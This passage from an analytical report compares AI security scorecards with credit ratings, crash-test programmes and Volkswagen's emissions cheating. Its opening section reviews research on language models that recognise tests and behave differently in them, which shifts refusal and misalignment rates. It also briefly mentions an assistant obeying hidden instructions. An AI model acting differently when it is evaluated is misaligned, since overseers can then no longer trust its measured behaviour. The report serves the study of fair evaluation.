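If awareness explained every difference in this table, it would have raised the overall refusal rate by 10 points, from 34.7% to 44.7%. That estimate is probably too high, because the requests that most resemble tests may also be the ones a model would refuse anyway. The researchers therefore inserted different thoughts into the model's reasoning on the same requests. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between a thought about a safety test and a thought about a test of complex instructions. So the model's beliefs about a test can affect its refusals, but this experiment did not compare either belief with ordinary use.

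Other research, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), found that adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The effect can also go the other way. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it concludes that the request has no real consequences.

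Feng and colleagues help explain why the results are hard to interpret. In Alibaba's QwQ-32B, they found 5,000 neurons, or internal units, linked to remarks about tests. When they held these neurons at their usual level for other text, the remarks almost disappeared and the model refused less often. But the loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing. A tester who suppresses a model's awareness of being tested and sees more harmful replies therefore can't conclude that the model had made all the lost refusals only because it recognized the test, since the tester may have damaged its ability to refuse.

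The remarks are also an unreliable sign of awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the internal activity of six open-weight models to tell test prompts from ordinary ones, with varying accuracy. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty test contained no sign that the model had noticed the test. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write code differently in tests. When they removed every detectable remark about a test from one model's reasoning, a 7-point difference in its behaviour remained. A low rate of remarks is therefore only weak evidence that a score reflects the model's ordinary behaviour.

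Most of these measurements come from open-weight models, because outside researchers can't examine the internals of closed ones. Some evidence does come from closed models, but it concerns tests of misbehaviour, not refusals. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing signals linked to fake or suspicious content reduced the model's remarks about tests and increased its misaligned behaviour. OpenAI has reported that as it trained o3 and later models to be more capable, they reasoned more about their wider situation, which can include being in a test. A developer can therefore end up with a test-aware model without trying to raise any score.

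For a security scorecard, some of this awareness may be harmless. A reader commenting on the study of Olmo 3 points out that when a model thinks "the user is testing my limits", it may simply have noticed a jailbreak. A criminal's jailbreak might prompt the same thought and refusal. The score is misleading only if the model would treat the criminal's request differently from the tester's.

Testers can look for that difference by writing each request twice, once like a typical test question and once like an ordinary user's message. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends such rewrites, with several templates and controls. If a model refuses 95% of the first version and 80% of the second, the 15-point gap is a warning, provided that both versions are equally harmful. FORTRESS, whose requests are relatively realistic, prompted the fewest remarks of the five tests in the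 Olmo study, so more realistic wording can make a test less obvious.

Statistical checks can help too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extremely cautious during a test, either throughout or only on certain requests. They looked for unlikely patterns, such as refusing difficult cases but answering easy ones, and for sudden changes from the model's earlier results. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of the cautious runs. But the earlier results also come from tests, so a model that has always been equally cautious in tests would show no sudden change.

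The check for unlikely patterns also wrongly flagged 10% of normal models. If 5 out of 100 models were faking their behavior and the check caught all 5, it would also flag about 9 or 10 normal models. A publisher should therefore treat a flag as a reason to retest the model with more realistic requests, not as proof that its developer cheated.

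## What did credit ratings show about raters paid by those they rate?

Nobody appears to have shown that a commercial interest biased an AI security score, but economists have found strong evidence of such bias in credit ratings. A credit rating is a grade for how likely a company, government or security is to repay its debts. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue most of them. On the S&P and Fitch scale, AAA is the safest grade, followed by AA, A, BBB, BB and so on down to D, for debt in default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into three steps, called notches. Grades of BBB− or better are "investment grade", and the rest are "speculative grade", or junk.

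Unlike most AI scores, credit ratings can be compared with what happened later. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, collected ratings of Indian companies from 2010 to 2014 and recorded which companies defaulted the following year. Their counts give these default rates:

| Rating | Ratings in the sample | Followed by a default the next year |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 899 | 0% |
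| AA | 2,219 | 0% |
| A | 3,062 | 0.8% |
| BBB | 5,930 | 2.3% |
| BB | 4,570 | 5.4% |
| B | 1,840 | 13.5% |
| C | 187 | 27.3% |

The companies being rated paid for most of these ratings, but the ratings still ranked the risks correctly. A conflict of interest can therefore make a rating too generous without making it useless.

### Who pays, and who has to use the ratings

Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers, the organisations that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. One likely reason is that photocopying had become cheap, so subscribers could easily pass ratings on (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Under the issuer-pays model, investors get the ratings free, but issuers want high ratings so that they can borrow at lower interest rates.

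Regulation made ratings hard to avoid. Many pension funds and insurers may hold only investment-grade bonds, and banks must set aside more capital for bonds with lower ratings. An issuer that drops one notch from BBB− to BB+ can lose many of its buyers, even if its business has hardly changed. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt point out in *The Value of Ratings* (2024) that under such rules, even a rating that contained no information about risk could affect demand for a bond. US regulators also accepted ratings only from agencies they had approved, which made it harder for new agencies to compete.

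### The mortgage securities

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold the right to the repayments in slices called tranches. The lowest tranches took the first losses. If they made up 20% of the bundle, investors in the top tranche lost nothing until losses passed 20%, so the top tranche could get an AAA rating even if many of the borrowers were risky.

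The lower tranches were harder to sell, so banks bundled many of them into new securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sliced these up in the same way. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, described CDOs as a new source of demand for the lower-rated tranches. Much of a CDO could be rated AAA even though none of the tranches in it were. Those ratings were reasonable only if the underlying loans were unlikely to fail together, but the loans did fail together when house prices fell across the United States.

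In 2006, Moody's gave AAA ratings to $869 billion of mortgage securities, and 83% of them later lost that rating, according to figures from the commission's hearings reported in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. The Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* says that Moody's and S&P began downgrading in July 2007 and eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA mortgage ratings to junk. Past defaults had given investors little warning, since only 0.04% of the mortgage securities S&P had originally rated AAA had defaulted by mid-September 2007, according to S&P figures cited in the same report.

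The agencies had a motive to give high ratings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three largest agencies' combined revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year, mostly because of complex securities like these. But an agency with no conflict of interest could also have failed to foresee the fall in house prices. To tell bias from an honest mistake, researchers needed cases in which agencies were paid differently for rating the same level of risk.

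### How large was the bias?

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers in 1974. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A stronger economy can't explain this, because it would have affected Moody's ratings of the same bonds as well.

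S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which Jiang and colleagues estimated saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The increase occurred only among bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which suggests that the payments caused it. But the comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before 1974.

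Baghai and Becker had data on defaults, so they could test accuracy. They studied agencies that also sold consulting, such as advice on managing risk, to the companies they rated. Since 2010, India has required agencies to disclose which companies buy these services. The buyers are mostly strong companies. About 31% of AAA ratings in the sample went to consulting clients, but less than 1% of speculative-grade ratings did, so a simple comparison of clients with other companies would exaggerate the bias. Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. Agencies that had sold the company consulting rated it 0.3 notches higher, on average, than agencies that hadn't.

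Default rates are evidence against an innocent explanation for this gap, which is that an agency may learn as a consultant that a company is safer than it looks. If that were the reason, consulting clients would default no more often than other companies with the same rating. They defaulted more often, and the difference grew with the amount they paid.

An average of 0.3 notches could mean that three clients in ten gained a full notch and the rest gained nothing. The effect was especially large near thresholds such as BBB−, where one notch matters most. Baghai and Becker also mention a small US study that found no link between fees and ratings, though its margin of error was wide.

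The adjustments to CDO ratings were much larger. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) used data on 916 CDOs from one of the top agencies. The agency's model calculated how much of each CDO could safely be rated AAA, and the agency then decided how much to rate AAA. According to a 2009 draft by Griffin and Tang, 84% of the agency's adjustments to the model's result were upward. On average, they added 12.1% of the CDO's value to the AAA tranche.

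The CDOs that looked worst in the model received the most help:

| CDOs, by model result | AAA share in the model | AAA share the agency allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 42.6% | 69.4% |
| Highest fifth | about 85% | 85.3% |

Griffin and Tang found that features that could justify overruling the model, such as an experienced CDO manager or extra insurance, didn't explain the analysts' adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. The agency had also relaxed its own standard. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default standard for AA. After accounting for both problems, Griffin and Tang concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. Their results show that the agency was too generous, but they don't prove that fees were the reason.

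### Would more raters, or different customers, help?

Becker and Milbourn tested whether competition improves ratings, as many policymakers expected, by studying Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew more in some industries than in others. Where it grew more, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. In one calculation, speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

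Becker and Milbourn's explanation is that an agency protects its reputation for accuracy because it expects to profit from it later, so the reputation is worth less if competitors will take some of those profits. Later research disputes the finding. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The evidence on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Adding competitors therefore does not reliably reduce ratings inflation, though it may not always make it worse.

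Having investors pay for ratings again might not remove the conflict of interest either. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who have to follow rules about ratings may want this, because it lets them earn more interest on risky bonds without holding the extra capital.

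Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model as less biased than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with lower ratings defaulted more often over ten years. This is a fair defence of the order of the ratings, but it doesn't show that AAA securities almost never defaulted, which is what a pension fund buying them wanted.

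### Ratings shopping

An issuer can also get an inflated rating from honest agencies by asking several for a rating and publishing only the most favourable, a practice called ratings shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp argued in 2009 that this problem grows as securities become more complex, because the agencies' estimates then differ more.

Suppose that three agencies estimate the share of investors' money that two securities will lose. The true figure is 2% for both, and the agencies' estimates are right on average:

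| | Agency 1 | Agency 2 | Agency 3 | Average | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bond | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Complex security | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Shopping for the best rating makes the complex security look half as risky as it is, but gains the issuer of the simple bond almost nothing. This could explain why ratings became so inflated only in the 2000s, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s.

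Ratings shopping works only if the issuer can keep the other ratings from being published. Becker and Milbourn note that Moody's and S&P rate essentially all corporate bonds sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer pays. A bond issuer therefore can't stop publication of a rating it dislikes, even by refusing to pay. A CDO issuer could prevent a rating by withholding the information the agency needed to produce it.

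However, shopping doesn't explain everything that went wrong with CDOs. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, the opposite of what shopping alone would predict. It also found that agencies adjusted their results upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient, which is known as catering. A rule that every rating must be published would prevent shopping, but it wouldn't stop agencies from raising their ratings to win business.

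### Penalties for bad ratings

The US Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies and for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to punish them. It also required agencies to disclose their methods and the accuracy of their past ratings, and required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their own rules.

A part of the Dodd-Frank Act that made agencies legally liable as experts for ratings in the official documents for new securities failed almost immediately. According to *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, by Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, the market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those securities.

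Dimitrov and colleagues also compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act, using data from 2006 to 2012. After controlling for the state of the economy and of each company, they found that the odds of a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high after the act as before. An increase of that size would, for example, raise a 30% share of speculative-grade bonds to about 34%. The odds of a "false warning", a speculative-grade rating for a bond that did not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

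The name "false warning" is too harsh, because a bond with a 5% chance of defaulting within a year deserves a speculative grade, even though 95% of such bonds won't default in that time. Investors' reactions are better evidence that ratings had become less useful. A downgrade lowered a bond's price by 1.02% on average before the act and by 0.65% after it, and the fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%.

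Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting themselves from lawsuits. An agency may be sued for giving a high rating to a company that fails, but hardly anyone sues over a low rating for a company that survives. This caution hurt borrowers. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) found in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested less after the act than similar companies with no rating.

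These studies cover corporate bonds, where the ratings had been much better than those of mortgage securities. Regulation may have done more good elsewhere. The study of government debt found that pressure from regulators weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win market share. But the problem persisted in complex securities. Griffin (2020) found that 8% of AAA tranches in securities backed by company loans did not meet S&P's own modelling criteria at the time. Griffin also has a commercial interest, as the owner of research and consulting firms that work on financial questions.

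### Changing who hires the auditor

The best evidence that this conflict of interest can be fixed comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The rules already barred auditors from inspecting the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator ban those who filed false reports. Yet the reports were so unreliable that the regulator hardly used them.

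Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half the factories for the new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
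- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, compared with the 24,000 or so that factories paid under the old system.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' received more money.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The old fee was less than a proper audit usually cost, which suggests that some auditors never took all the measurements. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement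 didn't come just from hiring more honest people.

Factories in the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. The dirtiest factories improved the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Accurate reports would have been much less useful if the regulator had ignored them.

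Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor who needs to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient even if someone checks the work, and one with a generous fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked. In 2015 the regulator adopted new rules. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that they include random assignment and a second check of auditors' work.

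The European Union has tried a less radical remedy for ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Since July 2026, it has barred providers of these ratings from selling consulting, although a separate company in the same group may still do so. It's too early to know whether this works, but the Indian evidence is discouraging. The agencies that Baghai and Becker studied sold consulting through separate subsidiaries, with firewalls between the two businesses, and still favoured their consulting clients. A disclosure rule like India's would at least let outsiders check ESG ratings for the same bias.

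### How far the comparison with AI scores goes

The Indian study is the closest match for a company such as Gray Swan, which sells services to some of the developers whose models it ranks. The study suggests that buyers should ask about all payments from a developer to the rater, not just fees for the scores.

Ratings shopping is a much smaller risk with public scorecards than with the outside tests in system cards. Most scorecards are free to read, and their publishers test models without being asked. A developer that dislikes its F5 score can't hide it, just as a company can't stop Moody's from rating its bonds. Unlike credit-rating agencies, which gain from high ratings, scorecard publishers that sell guardrails gain from low scores.

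AI scores also lack the legal force of credit ratings. Some investors may buy only bonds above a certain rating, but no similar rule requires companies to buy only models above a certain score. If governments set a minimum score for the models they buy, as FAR.AI has suggested, developers just below it would have much more to gain from a lenient tester. The bias in India was especially large around thresholds of this kind.

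The biggest difference is how people learn that a rating was wrong. A missed bond payment has a date and an amount, and the lenders notice. If the insurer's email assistant follows hidden instructions and sends a customer's file to a stranger, perhaps nobody will notice, and if the insurer does, it may not tell anyone. Even a list of known incidents would be hard to interpret. Suppose companies report five break-ins involving a model that scored 90 and five involving one that scored 70. The first model may have ten times as many users, or its users may be better at detecting attacks. Nobody can yet produce a table for AI scores like the one for Indian ratings at the start of this section.

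But AI scores are easier to check than credit ratings in one respect. A second tester can attack the same model a week later, whereas nobody can put a company through a recession to find out whether it deserved its AAA rating. The rechecks used in Gujarat would suit AI scorecards. A group of large buyers could pick a fifth of a publisher's results at random and pay another laboratory to repeat those tests with the same prompts and settings. This would catch a publisher that had favoured a client when judging the replies, but it wouldn't show whether the attacks in the test resemble those criminals use.

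## Did crash-test ratings make cars safer?

A crash test, like a jailbreak test, only imitates the danger that buyers worry about. But researchers can compare crash-test results with what happens on the road, because the US government records every fatal road crash and the Swedish police record serious injuries. For the most part, cars that did well in the laboratory also protected people on the road. There is also good evidence that ratings led manufacturers to strengthen their cars, though in one well-documented case many manufacturers strengthened only the side that the testers hit.

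### Three testing programmes

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began its taxpayer-funded New Car Assessment Program in 1979. The agency crashed cars into a barrier at 35 mph with belted dummies in the front seats, and measured the forces on each dummy's head, chest and thighs. The legal safety standard used a 30 mph crash, so doing well in the programme was harder than meeting the standard.

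The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) began its own crash-test ratings in 1995. Auto insurers pay for all of its work, according to IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004). In its original test, the car hit a barrier at 40 mph with 40% of its width, on the driver's side, which puts more strain on the car's structure than a full-width crash. IIHS rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It added a side-impact test in 2003.

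Euro NCAP, which rates cars' safety in stars, published its first results in 1997. According to its *The Car Selection Explained*, each member organisation pays for the assessment of at least one model a year, but manufacturers can also pay to have their own cars assessed. Euro NCAP therefore has some of the conflict of interest found in credit ratings. It limits the risk by using the same procedure whoever pays and by controlling which cars it tests. It generally buys them anonymously from dealers, or picks them at random from early production if the model isn't on sale yet. NHTSA and IIHS also generally buy from dealers. A manufacturer would therefore find it hard to supply a specially strengthened car. Meta did something similar when it supplied Chatbot Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that the public couldn't use.

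### Do better-rated cars protect people better?

Death rates alone can't show whether crash-test ratings made cars safer, because they depend so much on who drives the car. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994) reports that, among cars from the mid-1980s, the Chevrolet Corvette had 520 deaths a year per million registered cars and the Volvo 740/760 had 60. This doesn't mean that a Corvette is nine times as dangerous in the same crash. Adjusting for the drivers' age and sex isn't enough to fix the problem. The Chevrolet Nova and the four-door Toyota Corolla were essentially the same car, yet the Nova's death rate was still 36% higher after such an adjustment.

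Kahane, who worked for NHTSA, solved most of this problem by studying head-on collisions. Both drivers are in the same crash, so it hardly matters which of them was driving badly. He found 396 fatal collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and NHTSA had tested both models, or near-identical ones. He then used the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex to calculate how many deaths to expect.

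In 125 of the collisions, one car's dummy had recorded a chest force above 56 g in the laboratory and the other's had not. The cars with the higher force had 80 driver deaths, against an expected 68.2. The cars with the lower force had 74, against an expected 77.6. The reduction in risk was therefore:

1 − (74 ÷ 80) ÷ (77.6 ÷ 68.2) = 19%

When all the measurements were combined, drivers of cars with good scores had a 20% to 25% lower risk of death than drivers of equally heavy cars with poor scores. But Kahane found no significant difference between cars with excellent scores and cars with average ones. The test was better at identifying bad cars than at ranking good ones, and many AI scorecards have the same limitation.

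The force on the dummy's thighs predicted deaths about as well as the force on its chest, although leg injuries are seldom fatal. This is partly because well-designed cars tend to do well on every measurement. A measurement like this is useful only while manufacturers improve the whole car. A manufacturer that just padded the area around the knees would have improved its score without saving many lives.

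Lie and Tingvall's *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (2002) used a similar method on Swedish police reports of two-car crashes. For each star rating, it divided the number of severely or fatally injured drivers in cars with that rating by the number in the cars they collided with. A ratio below 1 means the rated cars protected their drivers better than the other cars did.

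Weight complicates the comparison, because a heavier car slows down less abruptly when it hits a lighter one. Lie and Tingvall estimated that each 100 kg changed the risk by 7% and recalculated the ratios without this effect:

| Rating | Average weight | Injury ratio | Injury ratio without the effect of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stars | 1,260 kg | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Three stars | 1,450 kg | 0.61 | 0.75 |
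| Four stars | 1,362 kg | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Before adjusting for weight, three-star cars look slightly safer than four-star cars, but only because they were heavier. After the adjustment, the risk is 16% lower in three-star cars than in two-star cars, and 21% lower in four-star cars than in two-star cars, though the four-star figure comes from only 59 collisions. Lie and Tingvall put the overall advantage of three- and four-star cars over two-star and unrated cars at about 30%, and found no advantage for minor injuries.

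Estimates for the IIHS tests are larger but less certain. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) found that in head-on crashes, the odds of a driver's death were 74% lower in a car rated good than in one rated poor, with a confidence interval of 28% to 91%. IIHS (2025) gives a figure of 46% for the same test.

Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, studied crashes from 2000 to 2009. They included only models with standard side airbags, so that the airbags alone couldn't explain the results. In cars rated good, 92 drivers died per 100,000 left-side crashes, compared with 347 in cars rated poor. After controlling for the drivers' age and sex and the vehicles' type and weight, they estimated that drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in such crashes than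 drivers of cars rated poor.

That estimate may be too high. Cars with a good side rating also had 65% fewer deaths per registered vehicle in rear crashes, which the side test doesn't measure. Teoh and Lund's explanation is that a stronger passenger compartment helps in every kind of crash. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if careful drivers tended to buy better-rated cars. Comparing deaths per crash removes much of this bias, but not all, because drivers of poor-rated cars may have had more violent crashes.

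The largest of these studies, *Developments in car crash safety* by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, also supports the ratings. It analysed about 202,000 two-car crashes in Sweden and found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was 22% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, and the risk of death was 40% lower. In 2010, Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall had found a similar reduction for serious and fatal injuries together (23%), and a 68% reduction for deaths alone, with a margin of error of 32 points.

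A British study, *Real-world performance of vehicle crash test* (Segui-Gomez, Lopez-Valdes and Frampton, 2010), examined 1,259 cases from crashes similar to Euro NCAP's tests and found no significant link between scores and deaths or severe injuries. But the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. In one comparison, the odds of a severe head injury for drivers in a lower-rated group could have been anywhere from 80% lower to 70% higher than for drivers in the best-rated group.

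Kahane, Farmer, Teoh and Lund all evaluated their own employers' tests, so the Swedish results are valuable support. The evidence as a whole makes it very likely that better-rated cars protect people better, probably by roughly a fifth to a half in the kinds of crash the tests imitate.

### Did the ratings cause manufacturers to improve?

Ratings could predict safety without improving it. As Lie and Tingvall point out, manufacturers that already care about safety generally do well in the tests.

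Cars improved after testing began. By Kahane's combined measure, 49% of US cars from 1979 to 1982 had poor scores, compared with 9% of those from 1987 to 1991, and the risk of death in a head-on collision fell by 24%. But the government had also begun to require automatic protection, such as airbags, so Kahane didn't credit the ratings with the whole improvement. The effect of the side-test ratings is also hard to isolate. The share of tested vehicles that IIHS rated good rose from 17% in 2003 to 100% in 2010, but during those years carmakers also promised to install side airbags and the government tightened its rules.

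Much better evidence that ratings made cars safer comes from the small-overlap test, which IIHS introduced in 2012. Only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, as when the corner of a car strikes a tree. The impact bypasses most of the structure that protects people in other frontal crashes. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating.

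IIHS had always hit the driver's side, but in 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating on that side. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The RAV4's structure was pushed in up to 13 inches further than on the driver's side, and its door opened. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off completely.

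Both sides of a car are made by the same manufacturer, designed in the same year and subject to the same safety laws. If manufacturers had improved their cars because of better steel or a general concern for safety, they would probably have improved both sides. They most likely strengthened one side because IIHS tested only that side.

IIHS also repeated its older 40%-overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. Testers in countries where people drive on the left run that test on the right side of the car, so manufacturers that sold a model worldwide had a reason to strengthen both sides. But only IIHS ran the small-overlap test. Two cars are a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if manufacturers respond to tests.

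The manufacturers weren't necessarily cheating. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger. The changes also helped. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of those rated poor. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014, and a buyer who saw a good rating couldn't know that it might not apply to passengers.

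IIHS started rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its top award for 2018. Ten of the 13 midsize cars in the first group earned a good rating, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). Small SUVs are a fairer comparison with the 2016 tests, and five of seven earned a good rating in April 2018, according to FenderBender's *IIHS rates five small SUVs good* (2018). Some manufacturers had evidently started work before the ratings began. IIHS engineer Becky Mueller says in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) that many of the midsize cars had passenger airbags that seemed designed to do well in the test.

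A scorecard publisher could copy the 2016 experiment by occasionally running a test it has never scored that differs only slightly from its usual one, such as the same requests in another language. If models do much worse on the new test, developers have probably strengthened them only against the usual one.

### When every car gets top marks

A test that works well eventually stops distinguishing between products. By 2016, every vehicle tested in IIHS's older frontal test had earned a good rating for more than four years. Such a test may still keep manufacturers from letting safety decline, but it no longer helps buyers choose between cars.

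The kinds of crashes that injure people also change as cars improve. Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes* describes an IIHS study of belted people seriously injured in frontal crashes, only 6% of whom had been in a full-width impact like the government's test. Cars now protect people so well in that kind of crash that most of the remaining serious injuries happen in other kinds, so the low figure doesn't mean the government had chosen a bad test.

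IIHS has responded by replacing its tests. The side test introduced in 2021 has 82% more crash energy than the old one. The updated frontal test adds a dummy in the back seat, where protection had lagged. The small-overlap test was also a response to saturation. Its 12% benefit is smaller than the older test's 46%, which suggests that gains are shrinking, although the 12% covers all frontal crashes and the 46% covers only head-on ones.

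Euro NCAP's 2026 rules are its largest revision since 2009. Cars now get a score out of 100 for each of four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. The stage with the weakest result determines the number of stars, with some allowance for a strong result in a neighbouring stage (Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*). A car also can't get five stars if it scores zero for protecting a critical part of the body, such as the head.

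RiskRubric averages its categories, so high scores in other categories can hide weak security. Under a rule like Euro NCAP's, the weakest category would determine the grade. That would suit buyers for whom good reliability can't make up for weak security.

The new tests also use more sizes of dummy and more crash speeds. Manufacturers had designed seat belts and airbags mainly for a mid-sized man, because the law required nothing else. Crashing a car for every combination would be too expensive, so Euro NCAP relies partly on computer simulations and on sled tests, which use only part of a car. Manufacturers run some of the sled tests themselves.

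Manufacturers may also predict their cars' results in the full crash tests. If the measured value is close enough to the prediction, Euro NCAP uses the prediction. Ellway and colleagues say this avoids disputes about random variation between tests, but a manufacturer could gain a little by making every prediction slightly optimistic. Ellway's co-authors include staff from Volvo and Joyson, which makes safety equipment, so the industry also has some influence on the tests, much as NVIDIA and Microsoft have on the Safety Index.

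Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026) reports that the first two cars tested under the new rules, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both got five stars. Two cars are too few to show whether the rules are too easy, particularly as manufacturers may have submitted their best models first. Euro NCAP plans to update the tests every three years.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

A steel pillar bends the same way in a laboratory as on a road, but software can be written to behave differently during a test. Volkswagen did this in its diesel cars, which had to pass a laboratory emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in September 2015 that the cars' software detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road,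 where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

Road tests helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating, which more laboratory tests of the same kind would have missed. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW X5, generally stayed within the limit on the road, which made it hard to attribute the Volkswagens' results to the equipment or the driving conditions.

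Volkswagen nevertheless blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions for more than a year. It recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted what it had done only when regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. The European Union has required on-road emissions tests for new types of car since 2017.

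Euro NCAP now also tests some software on the road. It drove each of the first two cars it tested under the new rules for 2,000 km. The BMW correctly identified 86% of changes in speed limit and the Zeekr 79%. Euro NCAP (2025) says the main purpose of its on-road checks of driver assistance is to find systems that annoy drivers, not to catch cheats. But the checks would also make it easier to spot a car that performed well only on a test track.

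Outsiders who suspect that an AI model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use have no equivalent of the portable meter that measures a car's exhaust on the road, because they can't read customers' conversations with the model. Its developer can read them within the limits of its privacy rules, and could let an auditor compare a sample of real refusals with refusals in tests.

### Which conditions do AI scorecards share?

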